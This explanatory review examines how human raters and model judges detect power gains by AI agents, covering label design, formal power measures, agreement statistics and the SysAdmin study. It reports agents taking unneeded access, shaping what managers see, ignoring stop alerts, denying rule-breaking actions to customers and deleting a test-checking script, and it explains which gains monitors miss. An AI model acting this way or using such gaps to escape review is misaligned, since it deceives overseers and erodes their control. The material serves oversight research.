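# AI-written critiques that show human raters hidden gains of power

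## What raters are asked to judge and which gains of power they miss

In AI-assisted oversight, one AI model helps people judge the work of another. Companies that build AI systems hire people, called raters, to compare answers, approve or reject plans, and read records of what an AI agent (a model that acts step by step through software) did. A rater's written judgement is called a label. Developers use labels to train and test models, so a mistake that many raters share affects both the training and the test results.

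Raters may have to judge whether a system has gained power. A power gain is an increase in an actor's resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs. For example, an agent that books flights needs a payment card, but not one that still works next year. Some gains are easy to see, as when an agent copies an administrator's password. People easily miss gains that come late or result from a step's consequences. A critique written by a second model might point out such gains, but it might also lead the rater to adopt the second model's mistakes. Much of the research is about which of the two happens.

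### From a rater's judgement to a trained model

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train a model on raters' labels. They first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then collect human judgements of its outputs and use them to train a preference model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. During fine-tuning, the preference model's score serves as the reward, so outputs that score well become more likely. Newer methods add synthetic data generated from a written specification, but human feedback remains central. Developers can also train a classifier directly on labels to detect power gains in agents' records.

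The trained model learns to predict the raters' judgments, including their mistakes. Let $G=1$ when a record $x$ contains a real power gain, and $L=1$ when a rater marks one. A classifier trained on the marks estimates $P(L=1\mid x)$, although the developer wanted $P(G=1\mid x)$. If raters catch a share $r_k$ of the gains of kind $k$, a record with a gain of that kind gets a score near $r_k$, even if the classifier could easily learn to recognise that kind.

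Raters' misses do more damage when they are concentrated in particular kinds of power gain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose raters catch 70 percent of every kind, miss the rest at random, and wrongly mark 2 percent of harmless records. A classifier trained on their labels will score real gains near 0.7 and harmless records near 0.02, so any threshold in between separates the two. The classifier then does better than its raters because their random mistakes average out. Now suppose the raters catch 95 percent of copied passwords but only 2 percent of accounts that never expire. The classifier will score those accounts about 0.02, the same as harmless records, so no threshold can separate them. The accounts that raters missed are also in the training data as examples of acceptable conduct.

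A pretrained model has some notion of power from its training text. A few good labels might be enough to get the model to apply that notion, even to kinds of gain that raters never marked, which could fill some of the gaps. But thousands of labels that pass never-expiring accounts as fine would push the model toward missing that kind of gain.

### Kinds of gain, and an example

Resources are money, computing time and tools. Access means accounts, permissions and credentials. Influence is the ability to shape what other people or systems decide. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, list acquiring resources and swaying other agents among the subgoals that would help with almost any final goal. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, uses five different categories, each with its own model judge: self-preservation,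 increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. Formal measures of power also exist, but raters need a question in ordinary words.

Gains also differ in when a reader can see them. A direct gain is visible in the step itself, an indirect gain follows from the step's consequences, and a long-horizon gain appears only well after the judged steps are over. These categories overlap, since many indirect gains are also slow to appear.

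Suppose a company asks an agent to get its expense reports out on time. The agent writes a script that collects receipts and fills in the forms, and creates an account in the finance system for the script to use, with no expiry date. It also changes the approval process so that managers approve reports from summaries the agent writes, instead of opening the reports as they used to. The reports go out on time, and the agent proposes the same set-up for other departments.

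| Step | What an unaided rater would probably see | What the step adds beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the script | Sensible automation | Nothing; the task needs it |
| Creates a finance account that never expires | A technical requirement, since scripts need accounts | Access that outlives the task (long-horizon) |
| Routes approvals through its own summaries | Less reading for busy managers | Influence over which expenses managers question (indirect) |
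| Proposes the set-up for other departments | Initiative, perhaps worth a higher rating | Nothing yet; if the company agrees, the same access and influence in more places (indirect and long-horizon) |

The example and the reactions are invented, though the reactions seem a fair guess. The account comes closest to a direct gain of power, because anyone reading the record can see that it has no expiry date. The summaries are harder to judge because they change no one's permissions. Managers can still approve or refuse, and the record would show them doing so, but the agent now chooses what they know when they decide. If a summary leaves out one odd hotel bill, the manager will probably approve it, whether or not anything in the agent aims at that result. To catch this, a rater has to predict how the summary will affect a manager who barely appears in the record.

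Measuring both recall and precision keeps a rater from scoring well by marking every step, including the script. Recall is the share of real power gains that the rater catches, and precision is the share of flags that point to real power gains. Suppose a batch of records holds 20 real gains, and a rater raises 15 flags, of which 12 are right. Recall is 12/20, or 60 percent, and precision is 12/15, or 80 percent. But if ten of the 20 gains were direct and the rater caught all ten, recall on the other ten is only 2/10. An overall figure can hide the failure that matters, so anyone who reports recall should report it separately for each kind of gain. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because no one can count the gains that everyone missed.

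Low precision is a current problem for model judges. Those in *SysAdmin* tended to treat merely excessive actions as power-seeking, so the researchers rewrote the judging prompts to correct for this. They also collected human annotations for calibration, which is reasonable, but when annotators overlook a gain of power, a judge's correct flag looks like a false alarm.

### Why raters miss gains

Raters have little time and a growing amount to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Those reviewers are engineers rather than paid raters, and comments per line are a crude measure of attention. Still, their main worry also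 applies to raters: the quantity of output may overwhelm human review long before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided raters recruited online, taking the vote of three raters on each item. On 511 household tasks about whether a robot should carry out or refuse an instruction, the vote was right 84.7 percent of the time. On 105 records from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether monitors can spot sabotage by AI agents, it was right 61 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval that has a lower bound of 51 percent. The gap is consistent with the idea that people judge a visible hazard better than a pattern spread over a long record, although the two sets differ in many other ways. More time may not close the gap, since large increases in completion time did not consistently bring higher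 accuracy across the paper's data.

A rater who sees one step at a time has an even harder time spotting the gain. In the expense example, there is a reasonable excuse for each step, but part of the gain comes only from combining them. The account lets the agent enter expenses, and the summaries let it describe those expenses to the person who approves them. Shi and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a model split judging tasks into subtasks for people to answer. The method helped with fact-checking and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and left out whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

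Raters also lack knowledge of the wider system. To see the account as a gain, a rater would have to know how long finance accounts normally last and whether anybody reviews old ones. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) gives a small example, in which students audited agent skills, which are sets of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One student wrote afterwards about a visible setting, "I did not connect persistence=true to the agent operating as a background daemon", meaning a program that keeps running out of sight. This is a single remark from a survey with 11 respondents, so it illustrates how the lapse happens but not how often.

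Ngo and colleagues argue that human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless while getting useful results, and that gaining power often helps it get those results. They cite an OpenAI report that its o1 model found a misconfiguration in its programming environment, used it to reach a resource and the hidden information behind it, and completed its task in an unintended way.

Ngo and colleagues think that penalising such gains whenever raters see them can backfire. Gains that raters miss keep their reward, so training shifts behaviour towards those. If raters began to penalise accounts with no expiry date, a later model might create an account that lasts a year and a script that renews it.

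The weak form of the argument doesn't require the model to have any representation of its raters, because training reinforces whatever scored well. In an early example, a claw that was supposed to learn from human feedback how to grab a ball instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball. This looked like grasping, so the human supervisors rewarded it. In the strong form, the model can predict what its supervisors will catch and misbehaves only elsewhere. Ngo and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis about more capable systems. Their March 2025 revision adds an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which more training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct. Neither example involves a gain of power, so they support only the mechanism, but it looks as if it would work on any kind of fault that raters tend to miss.

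### What users approve of

The largest body of data near this question comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, but it concerns a different sort of power. They studied users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and asked whether conversations weaken the user, not whether the AI system gains anything for itself. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the potential for this to happen in a given conversation. It takes three forms. The assistant may distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion; the user may hand moral judgements over to it; or the user may leave value-laden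 decisions and actions to it. Deference alone does not count. These findings are loosely related to an agent's influence, because a user who lets an assistant decide gives it some influence.

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little bearing on the question. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion was the most common form of severe potential, at 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development.

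To check the grading, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales (the three forms, plus four conditions such as vulnerability that may make them worse). Claude Opus 4.5 matched the person exactly in 74 percent of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "moderate" would land within one level of everything except "none". With a single labeller, the check also doesn't show how far two people would have agreed. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step dropped about 12 percent of those that the full grading would have marked moderate or severe on some scale.

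To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. Where the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened, approval was well below the baseline if users had made a judgement or taken an action that did not fit their values, but still above it if they had taken on a false belief.

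This is suggestive for long-horizon gains, because people rated an exchange lower once it had harmed them and they knew it. Some of the drop is built in, though, since expressions of regret were among the signs that put a conversation in the low-approval group. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users also differ from trained raters, because they choose when to rate, have no instructions, and are judging conversations about their own lives. A trained rater has guidelines and usually no stake in the conversation, and might judge better, or might be bored and less careful.

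Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, which is closer to how models are actually trained. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the highest-scoring reply from sets of increasing size $N$. In this method, called best-of-$N$ sampling, a larger $N$ selects more strongly for replies the preference model scores highly. The share of disempowering picks barely changed as $N$ grew, whereas it would have fallen if the preference model had learned to penalise disempowerment.

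A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was close to indifferent to disempowerment. This might be because the labels behind it carried little information about disempowerment, or because the people who provided them noticed the problem but judged that other merits outweighed it. The prompts were synthetic and chosen to provoke, and the model that graded the replies was noisy, sometimes classifying very similar ones differently.

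### Help for the rater, and the missing trial

An assistant is any model that helps the rater. A flagging model reads records and marks the steps a rater should look at. A critic model explains what may be wrong with an output and why. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a judge, who may be the rater. Researchers treat critique and debate as approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

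To test whether AI critiques help raters detect power gains, researchers could give one group of raters the expense agent's records, give another group the same records with a critique attached, and compare the groups' recall and precision. Two searches of a large preprint archive found no published trial comparing raters' detection of power gains with and without AI critiques, though one may have been published elsewhere.

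The closest study, by Shi and colleagues, gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items in eight safety-relevant datasets, none of which is about gains of power. Some raters worked alone, some saw three candidate answers from a model with short reasons, and some worked through subtasks that a model had mostly filled in. The researchers could not confirm that help was randomly assigned, so they treat the comparison as observational. Aided raters corrected fewer of the model's errors than unaided raters did, which raises the problem of over-reliance, where raters accept an assistant's view even when it is wrong.

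Most of the evidence on flagging, critique and debate therefore comes from other tasks, such as finding bugs in code, answering questions about a text, or deciding whether a message is deceptive. It is uncertain how well this evidence transfers to gains of power, and it probably transfers worst to gains that matter only in the long run. A bug is already in the code when the reviewer looks, but the finance account does no harm when the rater reads about it and may only become a problem next year. A critic model that is good at finding bugs may therefore offer nothing useful about the account.

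## Writing the question about power that raters will answer

"Is this power-seeking?" is a poor question to ask raters, because "seeking" suggests an aim and raters seldom have good evidence of what an agent aims at. In the expense example, nothing in the record shows why the agent set no expiry date on its finance account. It may have copied a template. Under the definition in *SysAdmin*, power-seeking can occur even when an agent believes it is serving its assigned goal, so a rater who clears the account because the agent seemed to mean well is not applying that definition.

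Raters can also understand the word "power" differently. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reviews a long dispute over its meaning. Max Weber defined power as the probability of getting one's way within a social relationship, even against resistance. Michel Foucault thought of it as diffuse and embedded in everyday practices. A rater using Weber's definition might clear the agent's approval summaries because no manager resisted them, while a rater using Foucault's could flag almost anything.

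A yes-or-no answer also leaves out the rater's reason. Suppose two raters notice that the account never expires. One answers "no" because the script needs an account, and the other answers "yes" because this one will outlast the job. They agree about the facts, but the developer sees only that their labels differ.

### Five questions and a chain

It works better to split the question up:

1. What does someone gain?
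2. Who gains it?
3. At whose expense, if anyone's?
4. Does the task need it?
5. Does it last after the task?

This particular set has no trial behind it, but each question has some basis in research.

Raters classify the gain as resources, access or influence, and then name what was gained. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) defines power as a person's capacity to obtain the outcomes they want. This definition covers influence over a manager, but it also covers nearly every kind of useful help, so the other questions are necessary.

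The power may go to the agent, its user, the company that runs it or an outsider. If a finance director decided what went into the summaries, the director would gain influence over the managers, and the agent would only be the means.

The question about expense has to allow "nobody" as an answer, since *PowerBench* separates self-empowerment, where no one else loses, from disempowerment and power grabbing. But raters should look beyond the person who set the task. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so that the rest of the team struggles to meet. The researchers also built small simulated worlds in which an assistant helped one user while a bystander pursued its own goals. They compared how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next under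 the trained assistant and under a reference assistant. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds. These figures don't measure how often this happens in offices, but they show that a bystander can lose influence without anybody intending it.

Raters can judge whether the task needs the gain by using computer security's principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how rarely this happens in practice. With one common kind of access token for code repositories, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To decide what a task needs, raters can compare the grant with a smaller one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model grade whether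 each available tool would accomplish the user's core goal fully, partially or not at all. A rater could grade a more limited version of the finance account the same way. If an account that expires in 30 days would fully do the job, the task doesn't need one that never expires.

For duration, the rater writes down what would end the gain: an expiry date, a named person who will revoke it, or nothing.

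The form also needs a field for the chain of steps from the action to the gain, where the rater marks each step as recorded or predicted. The chain has one step for a direct gain and several for an indirect one. With the steps written out, a second rater can dispute a particular step instead of the whole label, and the developer can check the predictions, for instance by asking the finance team whether anyone reviews old accounts. Long chains deserve some suspicion. If a chain has four predicted steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the gain at the end has only a 41 percent chance.

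For the expense agent, a completed form might look like this:

| Question | Finance account | Approval summaries |
|---|---|---|
| What does someone gain? | Access: the ability to enter expenses | Influence over which expenses managers question |
| Who gains it? | The agent, and anyone else who controls its script | The agent, as the author of the summaries |
| At whose expense? | The finance team's, slightly; it has one more account to keep track of | The managers', who used to open the reports |
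| Does the task need it? | It needs an account, but not one without an expiry date | Arguable; managers could get the summary and the full report together |
| Does it last? | Yes, until somebody deletes the account | Yes, for as long as managers rely on the summaries |
| Chain | Agent creates an account with no expiry date (recorded); the job ends and nobody deletes the account (predicted); the script can still enter expenses (predicted) | Agent sends managers summaries (recorded); a summary omits an odd hotel bill (predicted); the manager approves without opening the report (predicted) |

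Someone who thinks slow approvals made the reports late could fairly answer "yes" on whether the task needs the summaries. The form shows the developer where that dispute is, but doesn't settle it. Filling it in also takes far longer than answering yes or no, so raters could not do it for every step of a long record.

### What formal measures count

Mathematical definitions of power might seem to make all this unnecessary. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the world as a set of states, among which an agent moves by choosing actions. A reward function $R$ gives each state a value and stands for one possible goal. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state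 $s$ and acts as well as possible. The power of a state is then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The expectation averages over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control which state it starts in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

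Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. If a state leads to only one final outcome, where the agent then stays, its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. If it leads to two, the agent can choose the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger draw. The larger of two draws is below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so its average is $\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx = 2/3$. With $n$ outcomes, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, so each additional outcome adds less than the one before.

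Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many non-optimal ways of making decisions.

In the theory, an action seeks power only relative to some alternative. Raters can use this idea directly, because "Does this account give the agent more power than one that expires in a month?" is much easier to answer than "Does this account give the agent power?"

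The numbers themselves are less helpful because they depend on the modeller's choices. Turner and colleagues point out that if $\mathcal D$ contains only a reward function that rewards shutdown, then shutdown has the highest POWER. The numbers also depend on how the modeller lists the states. Splitting one final outcome into two, with separate random rewards, raises the score from 1/2 to 2/3 although nothing in the world has changed.

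In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a similar trick against the theorems. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, but that reply gives up the counting of states that the result about shutdown depends on. Or the defender could accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy way to make them harmless.

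Thorstad's larger complaint is that keeping options open falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to reach its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that valued shutdown most could gain power by shutting itself down. This seems right as a criticism of using the theorems to forecast catastrophe, but it is a weaker objection to their definition of power. Raters need to know whether one agent ended up with more power than its task required, not whether catastrophe is likely, and a theorem about most reward functions is little evidence either way about one agent.

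Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure the power of people instead, which is closer to the question about expense. Their measure for a person $h$ in state $s$ is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person attains goal $g$, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. Someone who can choose between $k$ goals and be sure of attaining any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 gives reliable options more weight than gambles, and Heitzig and Potham use $\zeta=2$ in their experiment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much the same formula from axioms, one of which is this preference for reliability.

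A simplified case shows how the measure can detect the effect of approval summaries on a manager. A hotel bill is equally likely to be honest or padded. The manager might want to pay it regardless, refuse it regardless, pay it only if it is honest, or pay it only if it is padded. The last goal is perverse, but the measure includes goals regardless of their merit. A manager who opens the report and can tell whether the bill is honest can attain any of the four goals for certain, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the summary hides the difference, the two goals that depend on it succeed half the time, and the manager has $\log_2(1+1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)\approx 1.32$ bits. An older measure, empowerment, counts only how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. It would give one bit for the choice between paying and refusing in both cases, so it would not detect the loss.

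Calculating any of this for a real finance department, though, would require a model of its states, its people and their possible goals. Heitzig and Potham deliberately rely on the structure of such a model and avoid questions of meaning as far as they can. Raters have no such model, but they can ask whether a gain is legitimate, which the number of attainable goals doesn't show. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot that maximises human power might disable its pause button if it considers itself very helpful. Most raters would want to know who had agreed to that. They can also consider context if someone supplies it.

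Human judgement is less consistent than a formula, which gives the same answer every time. It also covers fewer possible consequences. A tired rater may consider only two, while a formula with a good enough model could cover thousands.

### Four hard cases

An agent may use administrator rights to install a program, as engineers do every day. If the installation requires those rights and they lapse afterwards, the agent has gained no power. If an ordinary account would have been enough, the extra rights are a gain, though a small and customary one. *SysAdmin* tuned its model judges not to flag unneeded administrator commands where these were standard practice, which reduces false alarms but makes what counts as need depend on custom. Raters could instead record the extra rights and leave the developer to decide how much to tolerate. Raters should be stricter if the agent also gives itself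 administrator rights for next time.

An agent asks to raise its computing budget from $1,000 to $5,000, and a manager agrees. The agent gains resources, but the manager has the authority to enlarge the task, so the task may now need them. The answer could change if the manager relied on a misleading estimate, which belongs in the chain. It could also change if she thought she was approving the increase for a single month, but the budget stays at $5,000 after the job is done.

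An agent compares suppliers, recommends one, and convinces the purchasing committee with a persuasive but accurate report. Every useful report influences somebody, and here influence was the task. If the committee could check the claims and could easily have chosen otherwise, it has lost nothing. Accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter, because a report can contain only true statements and still leave out the one that would have changed the decision. The answer also changes if the committee stops asking anyone else, because the agent then has a lasting position that it doesn't need to write the next report.

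People can come to depend on a system because it works. Suppose a payroll system runs so well that the company lets go of everyone who knew the old procedure. No step in the record looks wrong, and the system may have only done its job. But the company can no longer switch it off without missing payday, which gives influence to whoever controls it, perhaps a supplier negotiating next year's price. A measure of human power could reward the system here, because people attain more of their goals while it runs. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making an agent plan as if there were a small chance that it will later start to act at random or even against people's power. Raters can ask more simply what the company could still do if the system stopped tomorrow.

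Payroll is the hardest of the four cases because the answers point to a real and lasting gain of power, but a developer who penalised it in training would be penalising good work. It is safer to keep the label, which records that there is a gain, separate from the decision about what to do. For payroll, the remedy is probably to keep two people who can run it by hand.

### How far raters agree

Even with careful definitions, people disagree about power. Atif and colleagues had native speakers label 100 film scenes, 38 in French and 62 in Egyptian Arabic, after seven months of pilots and revisions to the guidelines. Two people independently labelled each film. For most features, the researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was 0.98 in French and 1.00 in Arabic on the characters' gender, and 0.85 and 0.97 on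 the broad category of their relationship, but only 0.57 and 0.44 on the difference in power between two characters.

The six models that Atif and colleagues tested did worse. Their agreement with the human labels on power difference ranged from 0.12 to 0.35 in French and from 0.08 to 0.23 in Arabic. Two of the models, which also took video, gave usable answers for only about 56 percent of the items. When models mislabelled coercive or reward-based power, they most often called it legitimate authority. Newer models may do better, and a quarrel in a film differs a lot from an agent's record. But an assistant with the same habit could reassure raters about gains of power that should worry them.

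Some of the human disagreement was about legitimacy. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw paternal authority where the other saw domination. Atif and colleagues regard such cases as ambiguous rather than as errors. If they are right, better instructions will not remove all of the disagreement, and a developer who keeps only the majority label keeps no record that reasonable people differed.

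Developers who use the form will want to measure agreement for themselves, and the plain percentage can flatter raters. Suppose two raters judge 100 plans. Both flag 10, both clear 80, and each flags 5 that the other clears. They agree on 90 percent. But when most plans are harmless, two people who clear nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

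Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, $P_e$ comes from each rater's totals. Each rater flagged 15 plans and cleared 85, so by chance they would both flag $0.15\times0.15=0.0225$ of the plans and both clear $0.85\times0.85=0.7225$. That makes $P_e=0.745$, and kappa is $0.155/0.255$, or about 0.61. Of the 20 plans that at least one rater flagged, both raters flagged only 10.

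A widely used scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, so this pair is at the boundary between the two. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study, uses the scale but describes its categories as arbitrary. For comparison, Martorell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 among annotators who only had to decide whether a model had refused a request, which seems easier than answering any of the five questions about power.

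Kappa also depends on how common flags are, as *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* points out. With agreement still at 90 percent, kappa rises to 0.80 if both raters flag the same 45 plans and clear the same 45, but falls to about 0.11 if they both flag just one and both clear 89. Real power gains are probably rare in most batches of records, so a low kappa may partly reflect their rarity, and developers should publish the four counts along with it.

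It makes sense to calculate kappa separately for each of the five questions. If raters agree about what the agent gained but not about whether the task needed it, the developer can tell them more about the task. High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because raters can all miss the same gains.

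## Using a model to flag suspect steps in long records

An agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, too many for the five-question form, so a flagging model first narrows down what raters have to judge. The procedure goes like this:

1. Someone who knows the job writes down the least access, money and authority it needs.
2. The flagging model receives that statement, the full record, and a list of the agent's permissions as they changed.
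3. The model marks each step that goes beyond the stated need and gives a short reason.
4. Raters judge the marked steps.
5. Raters also judge a random sample of records in which the model marked nothing.

The written statement of what the task needs gives the model something to compare the agent's steps with. One task in *SysAdmin*, where agents look after a Linux computer, is to create a user called "auditor" who can read the system's logs. An agent that also gives itself passwordless administrator rights has gone beyond what the task needs. When nobody has written down the need, the flagging model has to guess it, and *SysAdmin* notes that a model judge then faces the same uncertainty as the agent about what the task requires.

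The full record has to include what the agent did as well as what it told people. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested models as banking agents that had to follow conduct rules. In 26 percent of the 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule, two model judges agreed that its message to the customer denied the action it had carried out. A scripted question from the customer may have prompted the denial, but anyone who read only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal. Human graders need the full record too. The author had to correct nine labels because the first coding sheet left out an identity check that the bank's system had already run.

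Software should keep the list of permissions, because models lose track of them. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to follow a changing state over 100 turns. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they worked from the whole conversation, but held up when they had a verified summary of the current state. Three hundred steps after the expense agent created a finance account with no expiry date, the list would still show that account.

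### The 51 flags in *SysAdmin*

*SysAdmin* followed much the same procedure, in which a model judge flagged tasks and human annotators checked the judge's work. Seven models worked in an isolated Linux environment. Each run was a single conversation with ten tasks of up to 25 turns each. The researchers made ten runs per model under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In one condition, the instructions included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. In another, they included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The third condition included both messages and the fourth included neither. None of the instructions asked the agent to seek power.

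The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the instructions, every command, and the reasoning the agent wrote beside each one. It scored all five categories of power-seeking in one pass, so that a hidden way back into the system would not count under two categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, environment modification had the highest average score, at 0.024. Resource acquisition averaged 0.009, and self-preservation, increased autonomy and strategic concealment each averaged about 0.003.

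The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 percent, for power-seeking. The threat of termination did not raise the rate, which was 2.0 percent with neither message, 1.0 percent with the threat alone, and 2.1 percent with both. Task length mattered more, with the rate rising from 1.0 percent in tasks that took five or fewer turns to 8.7 percent in those that took 16 to 20. A long task gives the agent more chances to overreach and the judge more steps to misread.

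Two annotators, both graduate researchers in AI safety, then checked the judge's work.

| | Annotators: power-seeking | Annotators: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the task | 40 | 11 |
| Judge did not flag it | 0 (partly assumed) | 2,749 (partly assumed) |

Precision was therefore 40/51, or 78 percent, even after the researchers had rewritten the prompts to make the judge less strict. Some of the judge's scores still look harsh. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 half marks for self-preservation because the agent had written that it might repair some earlier failed tasks to get above 70 percent, although it did not do so.

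Many of the flags concerned work that an agent had made up. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the seven agents, and it was flagged in 6 percent of 400 tasks, which accounts for about 24 of the 51 flags. The agents could see the names of all ten tasks from the start, and this agent sometimes finished one task and then started on its guess at another. In one run it repaired a broken data pipeline, then wrote an unrequested report on some log files. In another it finished a log summary on its second turn, then installed two text-processing programs and wrote a script for an invented project. The judge gave both runs the maximum score for environment modification.

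The researchers attribute some of this to hallucination rather than strategy. The flags were still reasonable, because the agent had gone beyond its task and someone should have checked. But a rater who asks what the agent gained would find two common programs and an unwanted report. The researchers did not count hallucinated work separately, and they note that Gemini's score would have been lower if they had, so the 40 confirmed cases may include some of it. Their correction for false alarms doesn't solve this. It subtracted about 0.4 percentage points from almost every model's rate, regardless of where the false alarms occurred, and left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5.6 percent.

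The power-seeking total also depends on what the researchers left out. During some runs they sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the agent to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts, on the grounds that they came as user messages and were probably a trick. The researchers scored these refusals as resistance to goal modification, not power-seeking. An agent that ignores an order to stop keeps its access for longer, which could well count as a gain. But an agent that obeys any message with the right code is easy to hijack, and this code had been in the agent's instructions from the start.

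The researchers ran a positive control, a test on cases where they knew the answer, to check that the judge could detect power-seeking at all. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, widen its scope and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human evaluators agreed. This shows that the judge can detect at least some power-seeking. But an agent ordered to take privileges has no reason to be subtle, and if the judge read the instructions as usual, it saw those orders.

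### False alarms when real gains are rare

Precision of 78 percent would not carry over to a workplace where gains of power are rarer. By the annotators' count, 2,760 tasks were harmless and the judge flagged 11 of them, a false-alarm rate $f$ of 0.4 percent. If a share $\pi$ of tasks contains a real gain and the judge's recall is $r$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

In *SysAdmin*, the share of tasks with a real gain, $\pi$, was 40/2,800, or 1.4 percent. If $\pi$ were one in 1,000 and the judge caught every real case, it would flag 100 real gains among 100,000 tasks and raise about 400 false alarms. Precision would fall to 20 percent even though the judge was no worse than before, and raters would reject four out of five flags.

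According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records from its internal coding agents over five months and had about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from its own deliberate tests. At *SysAdmin*'s false-alarm rate, ten million harmless records would produce 40,000 false alarms. A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the model flags anything, but the model will then miss more real problems.

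Raters should also say why they reject a flag. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied model judges that check answers against source documents. People reviewed 25 flags that had looked like false alarms because the answer avoided the error the researchers had tried to induce. None was clearly a false alarm, and 22 had caught some other real error. An agent's record can also contain real problems other than the one raters are looking for. In one *SysAdmin* task, GPT-5.2 failed its tests several times and then deleted the script that checked its work. That is cheating more than a gain of power, but a developer would want to know about it.

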